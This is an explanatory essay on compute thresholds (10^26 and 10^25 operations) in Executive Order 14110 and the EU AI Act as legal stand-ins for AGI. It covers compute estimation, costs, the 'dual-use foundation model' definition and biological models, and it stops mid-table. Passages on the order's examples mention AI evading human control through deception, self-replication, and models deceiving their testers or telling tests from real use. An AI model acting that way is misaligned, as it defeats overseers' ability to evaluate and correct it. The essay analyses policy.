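# Compute thresholds and "dual-use foundation model" categories as legal stand-ins for AGI

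## Training compute and why lawmakers count it

A compute threshold is an amount of computation at which a legal duty, presumption or ban begins. A company that uses more than that amount to train an AI model has extra duties, such as notifying a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The two best-known thresholds are in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The order set its main threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the AI Act set one at 10^25.

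Both thresholds single out the largest general models because of concern about what such models could do. People who share that concern often talk about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Lawmakers chose to count the arithmetic used in training instead of making AGI the trigger in either law, partly because of how developers build these models and partly because of problems with the term "AGI".

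### Training, parameters and tokens

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that set how strongly the units of a large network influence one another. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

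This long first stage is called pre-training, and it usually uses most of the computation. It lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. In post-training, developers tune the model to follow instructions and to do better at particular things, such as coding. Running the finished model to answer someone's question is called inference. For a popular model, inference can in total use far more computation than training, but the thresholds don't count the computation used to answer users.

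Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes foundation models as general models of language, images or speech that can support a large variety of tasks. Older kinds of law, such as rules on medical devices or hiring software, apply to a particular use, but a foundation model has no single use when its developer finishes it. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the model itself therefore had to base their rules on one of its properties.

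### FLOP, FLOP/s and the 6ND estimate

Lawmakers chose to count training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or computing cluster. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. One chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

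Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the reasoning. To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or 4N. That gives 6N operations per token, and for D training tokens:

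C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU line. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in Meta's 2024 release, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reports, which is above the EU line and below the American one.

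The estimate fits "dense" models, in which every parameter is used on every token. It leaves out computation that grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once, though this is small for large models and ordinary passages. Where the estimate does not fit, a developer can instead multiply the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose models. One of its examples is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on A100s. At a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

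### What the lines cost

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost of training a model with 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Clark assumed the use of Nvidia's H100 chip, then the newest, rented at $2 an hour. The chip peaks at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with low-precision arithmetic, and Clark assumed that a well-run project gets 40% of that. Each chip then delivers 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69.4 million, while 10^25 costs $6.94 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failures, which raised the estimates to about $104 million and $10.4 million.

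These are 2024 prices for rented chips, without salaries or the experiments that precede a big run. Clark inferred from them that very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but many had spent more than $10 million, and that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, which would make a threshold fixed in FLOP cheaper to reach over time. If that pace held, Clark's $69 million would have fallen to about $35 million by spring 2026.

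### What more compute buys

Legislatures care about training compute because it helps predict how a model will perform. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss, the standard measure of error in predicting the next token, falls along a smooth power-law curve as parameters, data and compute grow. If developers split a compute budget well between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%. Lower loss tends to bring broader ability, though less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores jumped well above chance once training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, but they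 are patterns in past models, and how well compute tracks ability and danger is disputed.

### Why AGI is hard to write into law

A statute needs a condition that a company's lawyers can apply to a given model and get one answer. AGI has never been defined that clearly, and a machine could meet either of two early definitions without meeting the other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do essentially any work that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 for a book whose definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve new problems.

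*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that better evidence will not settle what counts as AGI. When researchers announced in 2023 that they saw "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Surveys had collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence some two decades earlier.

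Some researchers have tried to replace the argument over what counts as AGI with a measurement. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides that standard into ten cognitive domains from a theory of human intelligence and scores AI models with adapted psychological tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but they compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and they report a profile instead of a single score. A legislature that adopted their method would still have to decide whether AGI means beating the median person on all ten faculties or reaching the 99th percentile on all ten. It would also have to wait for better tests, because Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing ones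 for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking).

Even an agreed test would come late, because a model can't be tested before it is trained, and some of the duties lawmakers care about, such as guarding the parameters against theft, matter during training. Test results are also limited evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, and notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

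In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which defines its target by capability. Their summary describes superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. In November the libertarian magazine Reason objected, in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a "broad range", and the sponsors' summary gives no number or test to settle it. The bill has not become law. If it did, a court would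 have to choose between competing definitions in cases that carry prison terms.

### Why a count is easy

A count of operations avoids most of these problems. It is a single number, and a developer knows it early because the model's size and the amount of data are design choices. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that a developer would typically know a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins.

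Outsiders can also check the compute figure. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see how many ran and for how long without seeing the model's design or data, and a regulator can compare the hardware estimate with 6ND and ask questions if they differ. Heim and Koessler add that the figure is hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's benchmark score to avoid a rule and lose little real ability, but using less compute with the same training methods produces a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also mostly spares universities and small firms.

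Compute is only relatively easy to measure. Erben and colleagues point out that there is no standard method for different model designs and ways of training, and experts disagree about what the total should include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training and later tuning usually adds only about 1%. The AI Act also counts compute used to enhance the model after pre-training and before deployment. The Commission lets developers choose their method as long as, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the model with 100 billion parameters above, that margin gives a range of 6.3 × 10^24 to 11.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler reply that the exact method hardly matters, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right except for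 models near a threshold.

### Proxies and their errors

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Regulators often rely on proxies. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the US Environmental Protection Agency begins some of its ecological assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. Officials use these thresholds to decide where to look first, but exceeding one does not establish that harm will follow.

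Training compute is an indirect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks and power grids can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They conclude that a threshold should be a first filter that brings a model to a regulator's attention and triggers closer testing, and that the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs.

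A compute threshold can be over-inclusive, catching harmless models, or under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones, and moving it usually reduces one error while increasing the other. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time of the article, so a general threshold at that level would have covered many models that had caused no extreme harm. Heim and Koessler found that as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP. A threshold that high burdens almost no one at first, but it misses any dangerous models below it.

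Some dangerous models use too little training compute for any practical threshold to cover them. When researchers set MegaSyn, a small tool for designing drug molecules, to look for the most toxic compounds instead of the least, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents. MegaSyn is dangerous but not general. Fears about AGI concern the combination, which may be called dangerous generality, meaning broad ability at a level that could cause large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. Although a law against chemical weapons would need to cover MegaSyn, a law about dangerous generality could leave it to other rules.

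How well a threshold works depends on what its drafters wanted it to do. Three questions help show what that was: which dangers the text names, what quantity its trigger measures, and which models it covers. The first two answers show how indirect a proxy the quantity is for those dangers, and the third shows how well the proxy works. Heim and Koessler give policymakers a longer list of questions, which also covers where to set the threshold and which duties to attach to it.

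Calling these legal categories stand-ins for AGI is an interpretation, and each legal text could refute it. The interpretation is stronger where a law covers general models and lists evading human control among their dangers, or where its drafters said they had AGI or superintelligence in mind. It is weaker where the text deals with weapons, cyberattacks or trade, or where the drafters mainly wanted to know who was training large models. The level of the threshold is also evidence. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and *A Definition of AGI* gave the same model an AGI score of 27%, so by that measure the threshold covers models far short of AGI.

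## Executive Order 14110: the dual-use foundation model and the 10^26 line

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where a law passed by Congress allows it. Most of this order directed agencies to write guidelines and reports on subjects from hiring discrimination to privacy. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to make AI developers report on "dual-use foundation models", a category defined mainly by what a model can do. It also set an interim reporting threshold based only on how much computation the developer used.

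The order defines 33 terms, but AGI is not one of them. The closest term is "dual-use foundation model", defined in section 3(k).

### The definition, element by element

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. This differs from the usual meaning of "dual-use", which describes goods with both civilian and military uses.

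The requirements of broad data and wide applicability describe generality. The order does not define "broad data", but a large sample of the web would clearly count and a collection of chest X-rays would not. The order sets no minimum performance for wide applicability, so a model that performs fifty tasks badly would satisfy it. Self-supervision means that the training targets come from the data itself, as in next-token prediction. Nearly all developers of general models use it because it avoids labeling data by hand. But developers of narrow models use it too, and the word "generally" means that a model trained another way could still qualify.

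The parameter count in the definition is a proxy based on size, probably included to spare small developers. A model with 8 billion parameters falls outside the category however dangerous it is. The phrase "at least tens of billions" does not make clear whether the floor is 10 billion or 20 billion, and the order gives no rule for counting parameters in models that use only some of them on each token.

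Only the last element of the definition describes danger, and high performance on one dangerous task is enough to meet it. Because the element also covers models that could be easily modified to reach that performance, it includes a model trained to refuse harmful requests if a little further training would remove the refusals. Section 3(k) adds that a model meets the definition even when its developer gives it to users with safeguards against misuse, so a chatbot that declines to discuss nerve agents is still covered if the underlying model contains the knowledge.

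The order gives three abilities as examples of the danger, and the words "such as" leave the list open. One is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testing for this means comparing what non-experts can do with and without the model, and the order does not define "substantially". Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, written the day after the signing, pointed out that chatbots then seemed mostly to summarise the open web, where a determined terrorist might find the same information with a search engine.

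Another is powerful offensive cyber operations, through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. This was mostly a forecast in 2023. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI from June 2023, returned to the subject in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025. By then, Google's Big Sleep system had found significant, previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had reported an attack, which it attributed to China, in which AI carried out key parts autonomously.

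### Evading human control

The remaining example is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The more natural reading is that the model itself does the evading, although the odd verb "permitting" could also describe a model that helps a person hide something from the authorities, which would be ordinary misuse. Section 4.2 supports the first reading because it calls for the results of any tests for "self-replication or propagation", which only makes sense as a worry about what the software might do.

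On that reading, the clause describes the central fear about AGI, that people could lose control of a capable system that misleads them. Unlike a definition of AGI, though, it sets no level of intelligence. A fairly weak model would fit if it reliably deceived its testers. This example would not cover a system that beat human experts at everything but always obeyed, although the ones about weapons and hacking almost certainly would.

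It is hard to judge how much weight the drafters gave this clause. The order's statement of principles lists the most pressing security risks as biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers", and includes loss of control only by implication. Understanding AI noted that the order offered much less on deception than on weapons or hacking, and suggested this was because a system clever enough to deceive people in the world may also deceive its testers. That is a weakness in a definition that depends on what testers find. The same article nevertheless called the order a triumph for people who believe AI could threaten humanity's existence within a decade, since hardly anyone in Washington had taken them seriously a year earlier.

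### The interim triggers

A definition like this is difficult to apply. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, Henshall (2023) reported that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, believed experts did not know how to identify models dangerous enough to qualify. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set "technical conditions" for models and computing clusters and update them regularly. Until the Secretary set them, the numerical thresholds in section 4.2(b) applied.

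| Who had to report | What they reported | Interim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Training, security and test results | Any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 if mainly on biological sequences) |
| Anyone acquiring, developing or holding a large computing cluster | Its existence, location and total computing power | 10^20 operations per second at theoretical maximum, in one data centre, with networking above 100 Gbit/s |
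| US cloud companies, under regulations that Commerce was to propose | Foreign customers' training runs | More than 10^26 operations on a cluster that meets the line above |

The model trigger counts total operations, integer as well as floating-point, so a developer could not avoid it by training with integer arithmetic. The cluster trigger measures operations per second, and the two are easy to confuse. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (September 2024) describes 10^26 as a number of operations per second, which would be a million times the cluster threshold.

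A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. At the 40% efficiency that Jack Clark assumed in his cost estimate, it would take 29 days. Using Clark's figure of 2 × 10^15 operations per second for an H100 chip, such a cluster would need about 50,000 chips. The cluster trigger therefore covers roughly the machines that could train a reportable model in a month. The networking condition matters because chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so slowly connected chips would be of little use.

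The cloud provision used the 10^26 figure as a stand-in for hacking danger rather than for danger in general, as in the order's preceding paragraph. Commerce was to decide which models had abilities that someone could use in malicious cyber activity. Until it did, any model above the 10^26 threshold that was trained on a large enough cluster counted as having them.

### Where the definition and the trigger disagree

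Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter language model on 15 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Testers then find that after a few days of extra training, the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. The model is a dual-use foundation model because it was trained on broad data, has enough parameters, can be used in many contexts and has a dangerous ability. But its developer did not have to report it, because training used only about a sixteenth of the 10^26 operations set as the interim trigger.

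In the reverse case, suppose a carmaker trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 400 trillion tokens of road video, solely for driving, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The model isn't trained on broad data, has a narrow range of uses, and contains no information about weapons or hacking. Section 4.2(b) would still have covered it, because the section applied to "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations.

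A lawyer for the carmaker could argue that the 10^26 threshold matters only if a model is at least a candidate for the definition, because section 4.2(a) places the reporting duty on companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". The order doesn't settle this, and Commerce's later proposed rule didn't make it clearer. The rule's preamble describes the requirements as applying to dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions, but its operative text applies to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations.

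The first kind of mismatch was probably more common. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26 operations, dozens of times the minimum in the definition. Many general models could therefore exceed the minimum size without reaching the compute threshold, and only their developers' tests could show which of them were dangerous.

### What developers had to report

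Companies above the line had to describe their current and planned training of dual-use foundation models, and the physical and digital protections for that training. They had to disclose who owned and held the models' weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and the measures they had taken in response.

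The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help non-state actors with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

The interim text covers "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", which reads more like a duty to share results than a duty to produce them. A developer who had tested nothing would have had little to send, at least until NIST finished its guidance. Understanding AI nevertheless reported that developers would be required to run safety tests, and Buchanan said in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024) that the order held companies accountable for "actually doing the safety tests".

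The order also did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. "It doesn't limit what they can develop," Buchanan said in the same interview. ABC News quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asking what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 operations. Under this order, the developer would only have had to file reports, which answers much of his objection. His concern has more force against a future law that used the same threshold to restrict training.

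### The Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no AI law that let Commerce demand this information, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports and records, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents have mostly used the Act to get things made or delivered. Truman and Eisenhower used it to put defence contracts first during the Korean War, Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Trump and Biden to respond to the Covid pandemic.

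Commerce explained how AI reporting fits that power in the preamble to its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). It said that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already use AI, and that dual-use foundation models could improve their products. The government therefore needs to know how many companies are building such models and whether the models are reliable and hard to attack, and it might even need to stimulate their development. Someone who read only the preamble would think the government was mainly concerned about a shortage of good AI for the military, because the preamble mentions only at the end that foreign adversaries or non-state actors could use the models to build weapons.

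In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Ashley Mehra (2025) argues that the Defense Production Act did not authorise the order's disclosure rules. Mehra says the Act is about securing supplies of critical goods, and disclosure rules neither increase production nor build stockpiles. Mehra also argues that lawful uses of the Act have responded to concrete crises, whereas the order addressed speculative future harms and social problems, such as lost jobs, with no direct link to national security. Mehra groups the order with Biden's use of the Act to speed up baby formula production in 2022, which Mehra also considers unlawful.

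Mehra's history is persuasive about the Act's production powers, but less so about its power to gather information. A survey of who can build a strategically important technology looks like an ordinary industry study. It is harder to see why such a study needs continuous reports, or tests of whether a model can copy itself. Commerce answered that the armed forces cannot rely on a model whose dangerous behaviour they don't know about. That is reasonable, but the same argument could justify questions about almost any product the military buys. No court ruled on the matter before the order ended.

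The cloud provisions had a different legal basis. The White House told the Speaker of the House in a letter that it was acting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as part of a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

### The quarterly reporting rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security first gathered information through a mandatory survey, which it sent to companies on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. On 11 September 2024 it proposed replacing the one-off survey with a permanent system. Each quarter, a company would email the Bureau if it had done a training run above 10^26 operations, had acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing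 further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The proposal filled in some technical gaps. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as in the 6ND formula, and defined training to include fine-tuning as well as pre-training. For clusters, it raised the networking threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre, so it would have covered companies that link several sites. It also specified speeds "without sparsity", which excluded the higher speeds that chip makers often advertise but that chips reach only when many of the numbers they multiply are zero.

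The proposal might have opened a loophole by counting the operations in a "training run" rather than those used to train a model, as the order does. A company that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, paused, and then continued with another 6 × 10^25 would exceed the order's threshold. It is debatable whether this would be one run or two under the proposal, because it defines a run as "any process" by which a model learns from data.

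The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies, and that complying with the rule would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 330 hours each if there were 15. The Bureau also acknowledged that the model threshold "exceeds all or virtually all models in use", so the reporting system would apply mainly to models built in the near future.

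Commerce could also have used the proposed rule to replace the interim number with a technical definition of dangerous models. After nearly a year, it proposed 10^26 again. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. But Commerce invited comments on the numbers without offering a capability test as an alternative, which suggests that Scharre's remark was still true.

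### Where 10^26 came from

Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^26. The figure had appeared a few months earlier in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wanted rules for "frontier AI", which they defined as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They argued that such abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that models spread easily through theft or open release. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and ways to enforce compliance.

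In an appendix, they considered how a statute could define such models. A definition based on dangerous abilities would match the statute's purpose, but nobody could apply it before a model was trained. A simple alternative was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and they gave 10^26 operations as an example.

The order closely resembles this paper. Both include a category of general models defined by severe danger, a reporting system that lets the government monitor development, and the same number as a stopgap. The resemblance makes influence likely, but it doesn't prove that the drafters copied the figure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* records that compute thresholds had wide support from scholars and AI companies by then. Anyone who wanted a round number just above the training compute of the best existing model would also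 have reached 10^26.

That model was GPT-4. Understanding AI gave its rumoured training compute as about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the order's line. Compute for the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year, which would close the gap in roughly 14 months. Scientific American expected the reporting rule to apply to the next version of GPT. The White House had drawn a similar line in July 2023, when leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments covering models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already released. ABC News reported that the people who crafted such rules saw them as an imperfect way to separate the best existing systems from the next generation. This is the closest thing to a stated purpose for the number, and it concerns novelty more than intelligence. The government knew roughly what GPT-4 could do and wanted warning of whatever came next. Transformer's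 *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues similarly for a line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, on the grounds that existing models can't design bioweapons but larger ones might, and a threshold identifies which models to test.

Some safety advocates thought the threshold was too high. *On the Executive Order*, a LessWrong commentary, quotes one of them calling 10^26 "extremely high for a reporting requirement". The commentary argues that a much lower number would have immediately affected companies beyond the major laboratories, provoked a bad reaction and been hard to sell to the administration. This is one observer's guess, but if it is right, politics helped to set the threshold.

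### Did the drafters have AGI in mind?

Observers connected the threshold to AGI. *Reactions to the Executive Order* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who welcomed it as a way of "delineating AGI / ASI labs for special oversight" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Hammond was describing what the threshold would do, so his comment is not evidence of what the drafters intended.

Buchanan's own remarks are more cautious. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said the scaling laws published in 2020 convinced him that AI would matter for international affairs and that compute was central to it. He also said that the administration's controls on exports of AI chips to China did not depend on any assumption about AGI. Those controls are a separate policy, but they rest on the same belief about compute that makes a compute threshold sensible.

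In a December 2024 talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), published by CSIS as the transcript *International AI Policy* (2024), Buchanan described a shift from AI built for single tasks to "general purpose systems, without getting into the AGI discussion". He said these systems had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence". He was discussing the national security memorandum of October 2024, which came after the order, but the same attitude fits the order. The administration cared about generality but avoided deciding when it becomes AGI.

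The strongest evidence the other way is an interview Buchanan gave the journalist Ezra Klein in 2025, after leaving office, titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. "We were building a foundation for something that was coming," he said, adding that it was not going to arrive during their time in office. Klein was asking about AGI, so "something" can fairly be read as AGI. But Buchanan was describing the administration's work as a whole, including chip controls and the new AI Safety Institute at NIST, and he was speaking more than a year after the order was signed.

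Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan at CSIS, said that officials must include in a regulation the reasons that give them legal authority, but need not include every reason they had. He was speaking of the chip controls, but the point also applies to Executive Order 14110, which had to present AI reporting as a study of the defence industry. The order's text and the interviews support only the conclusion that the drafters worried about general models, included loss of control among the dangers, and expected much stronger systems within a few years. It is an inference that they saw 10^26 as a marker for AGI, and the level of the threshold counts against it, since five times GPT-4's training compute was only about one step up in model size.

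### Revocation, and what remained

President Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty to report ended, and Commerce never finalized its quarterly reporting rule. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) lists the orders that followed the revocation, on subjects such as AI education and exports of American AI. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, returned to the subject of dangerous models but used a classified test of cyber ability instead of a compute threshold. The 10^26 threshold remained mainly in state laws.

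The public knows very little about what companies reported. They had to answer the January 2024 survey, but the Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential. Eight months later, the Bureau would say only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. That same month, ABC News reported that no publicly available model had reached 10^26 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first to do so was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after the order was revoked. If so, no model released while the order was in force met its main reporting trigger. But developers must have been planning and running such training well before Grok 3's release, and they had to report their plans, so the government may have learned of some of these models before they were released.

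Some testing was voluntary and did not depend on the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model or its compute threshold. Buchanan said in December 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were letting the AI Safety Institute examine models before release "on a 100 percent voluntary basis".

The term "dual-use foundation model" was also used outside the reporting requirement. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The order had asked for the report because open-weight models are hard to oversee through reports from one developer, because once the weights are public, anyone can modify the model and nobody can recall it. NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that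 time. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and keep the ability to act if they grew. NTIA used the term to define what to monitor, and it attached no new duty to models in the category.

NIST used the term in voluntary guidance. Its AI Safety Institute published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and a second draft in January 2025, days before the revocation. The guidance recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, and decide before release whether their safeguards are good enough. Developers can follow it at any level of compute. It mainly covers harm that people deliberately do with a model, rather than a model evading human control by itself, which is the part of the order's definition closest to fears about AGI.

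## The 10^23 line for biological models

Executive Order 14110 also set a lower reporting threshold for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Companies had to report these models if training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the main threshold. At the 2024 prices in Jack Clark's estimate, that much computation would cost about $69,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

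This threshold fits poorly with the order's category of dual-use foundation models, because a model of proteins arguably lacks both the broad training data and the wide applicability that section 3(k) requires. The order gives no reason for the number, but section 4.4 shows the concern behind it. That section told agencies to study weapons threats "with a particular focus on biological weapons" and to have the National Academies examine the risks from models trained on biological data. A separate, lower threshold for biology makes sense only if a model can be dangerous without being general.

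### What biological models do

Biologists write DNA as a string using four letters and a protein as a string using twenty, one for each kind of amino acid. The order of the amino acids largely determines how the protein folds, and its shape determines what it does. A network can therefore learn from these strings much as a language model learns from text, by predicting missing parts. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* sorts these models by task. Some, most famously AlphaFold 2, predict a protein's shape, some design new proteins, and some learn general patterns that researchers can adapt to many biological problems.

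ESM3, released in June 2024 by the company EvolutionaryScale, is a general model. It was trained to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure and function. Biohub's *ESM3* describes how the developers then gave it a few structural details of a natural fluorescent protein and used it to generate new ones. They made 96 of its designs in the laboratory and found one that glowed dimly and was unlike any known protein. A second round of 96 designs, starting from that one, produced a protein about as bright as natural ones, although 96 of its 229 amino acids differed from those of its closest natural relative.

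The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released the DNA model Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes how they trained it to predict the next letter across 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. If the model assigns a low probability to a mutated sequence, the mutation is probably harmful, and this method works for many human disease genes without further training. Evo 2 can also generate long sequences that resemble the genome of a small bacterium or a yeast chromosome.

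### Why a narrow model could be hazardous

Halstead argued in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024) that a chatbot might help a novice do what experts can already do, while some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. The same ability can often be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that predicts how a virus will change helps vaccine designers, but might also help someone who wants to defeat the vaccine. Such a model can be small because it does not also have to learn language, history or computer code.

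Halstead thought that most of these tools present limited risks and that novices were unlikely to use them successfully, because the tools require both biological knowledge and programming skill. A design on a computer also harms nobody until someone makes it, and many designs fail in the laboratory. These obstacles reduce the number of people who could misuse a narrow model more than they reduce the damage a skilled group could do with one. Generality mostly affects the number of people, because a general model can supply the missing skill.

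### Which models crossed the line

Brixi and colleagues published compute estimates for several large biological models. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, gives figures for two well-known protein tools.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Relative to 10^23 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
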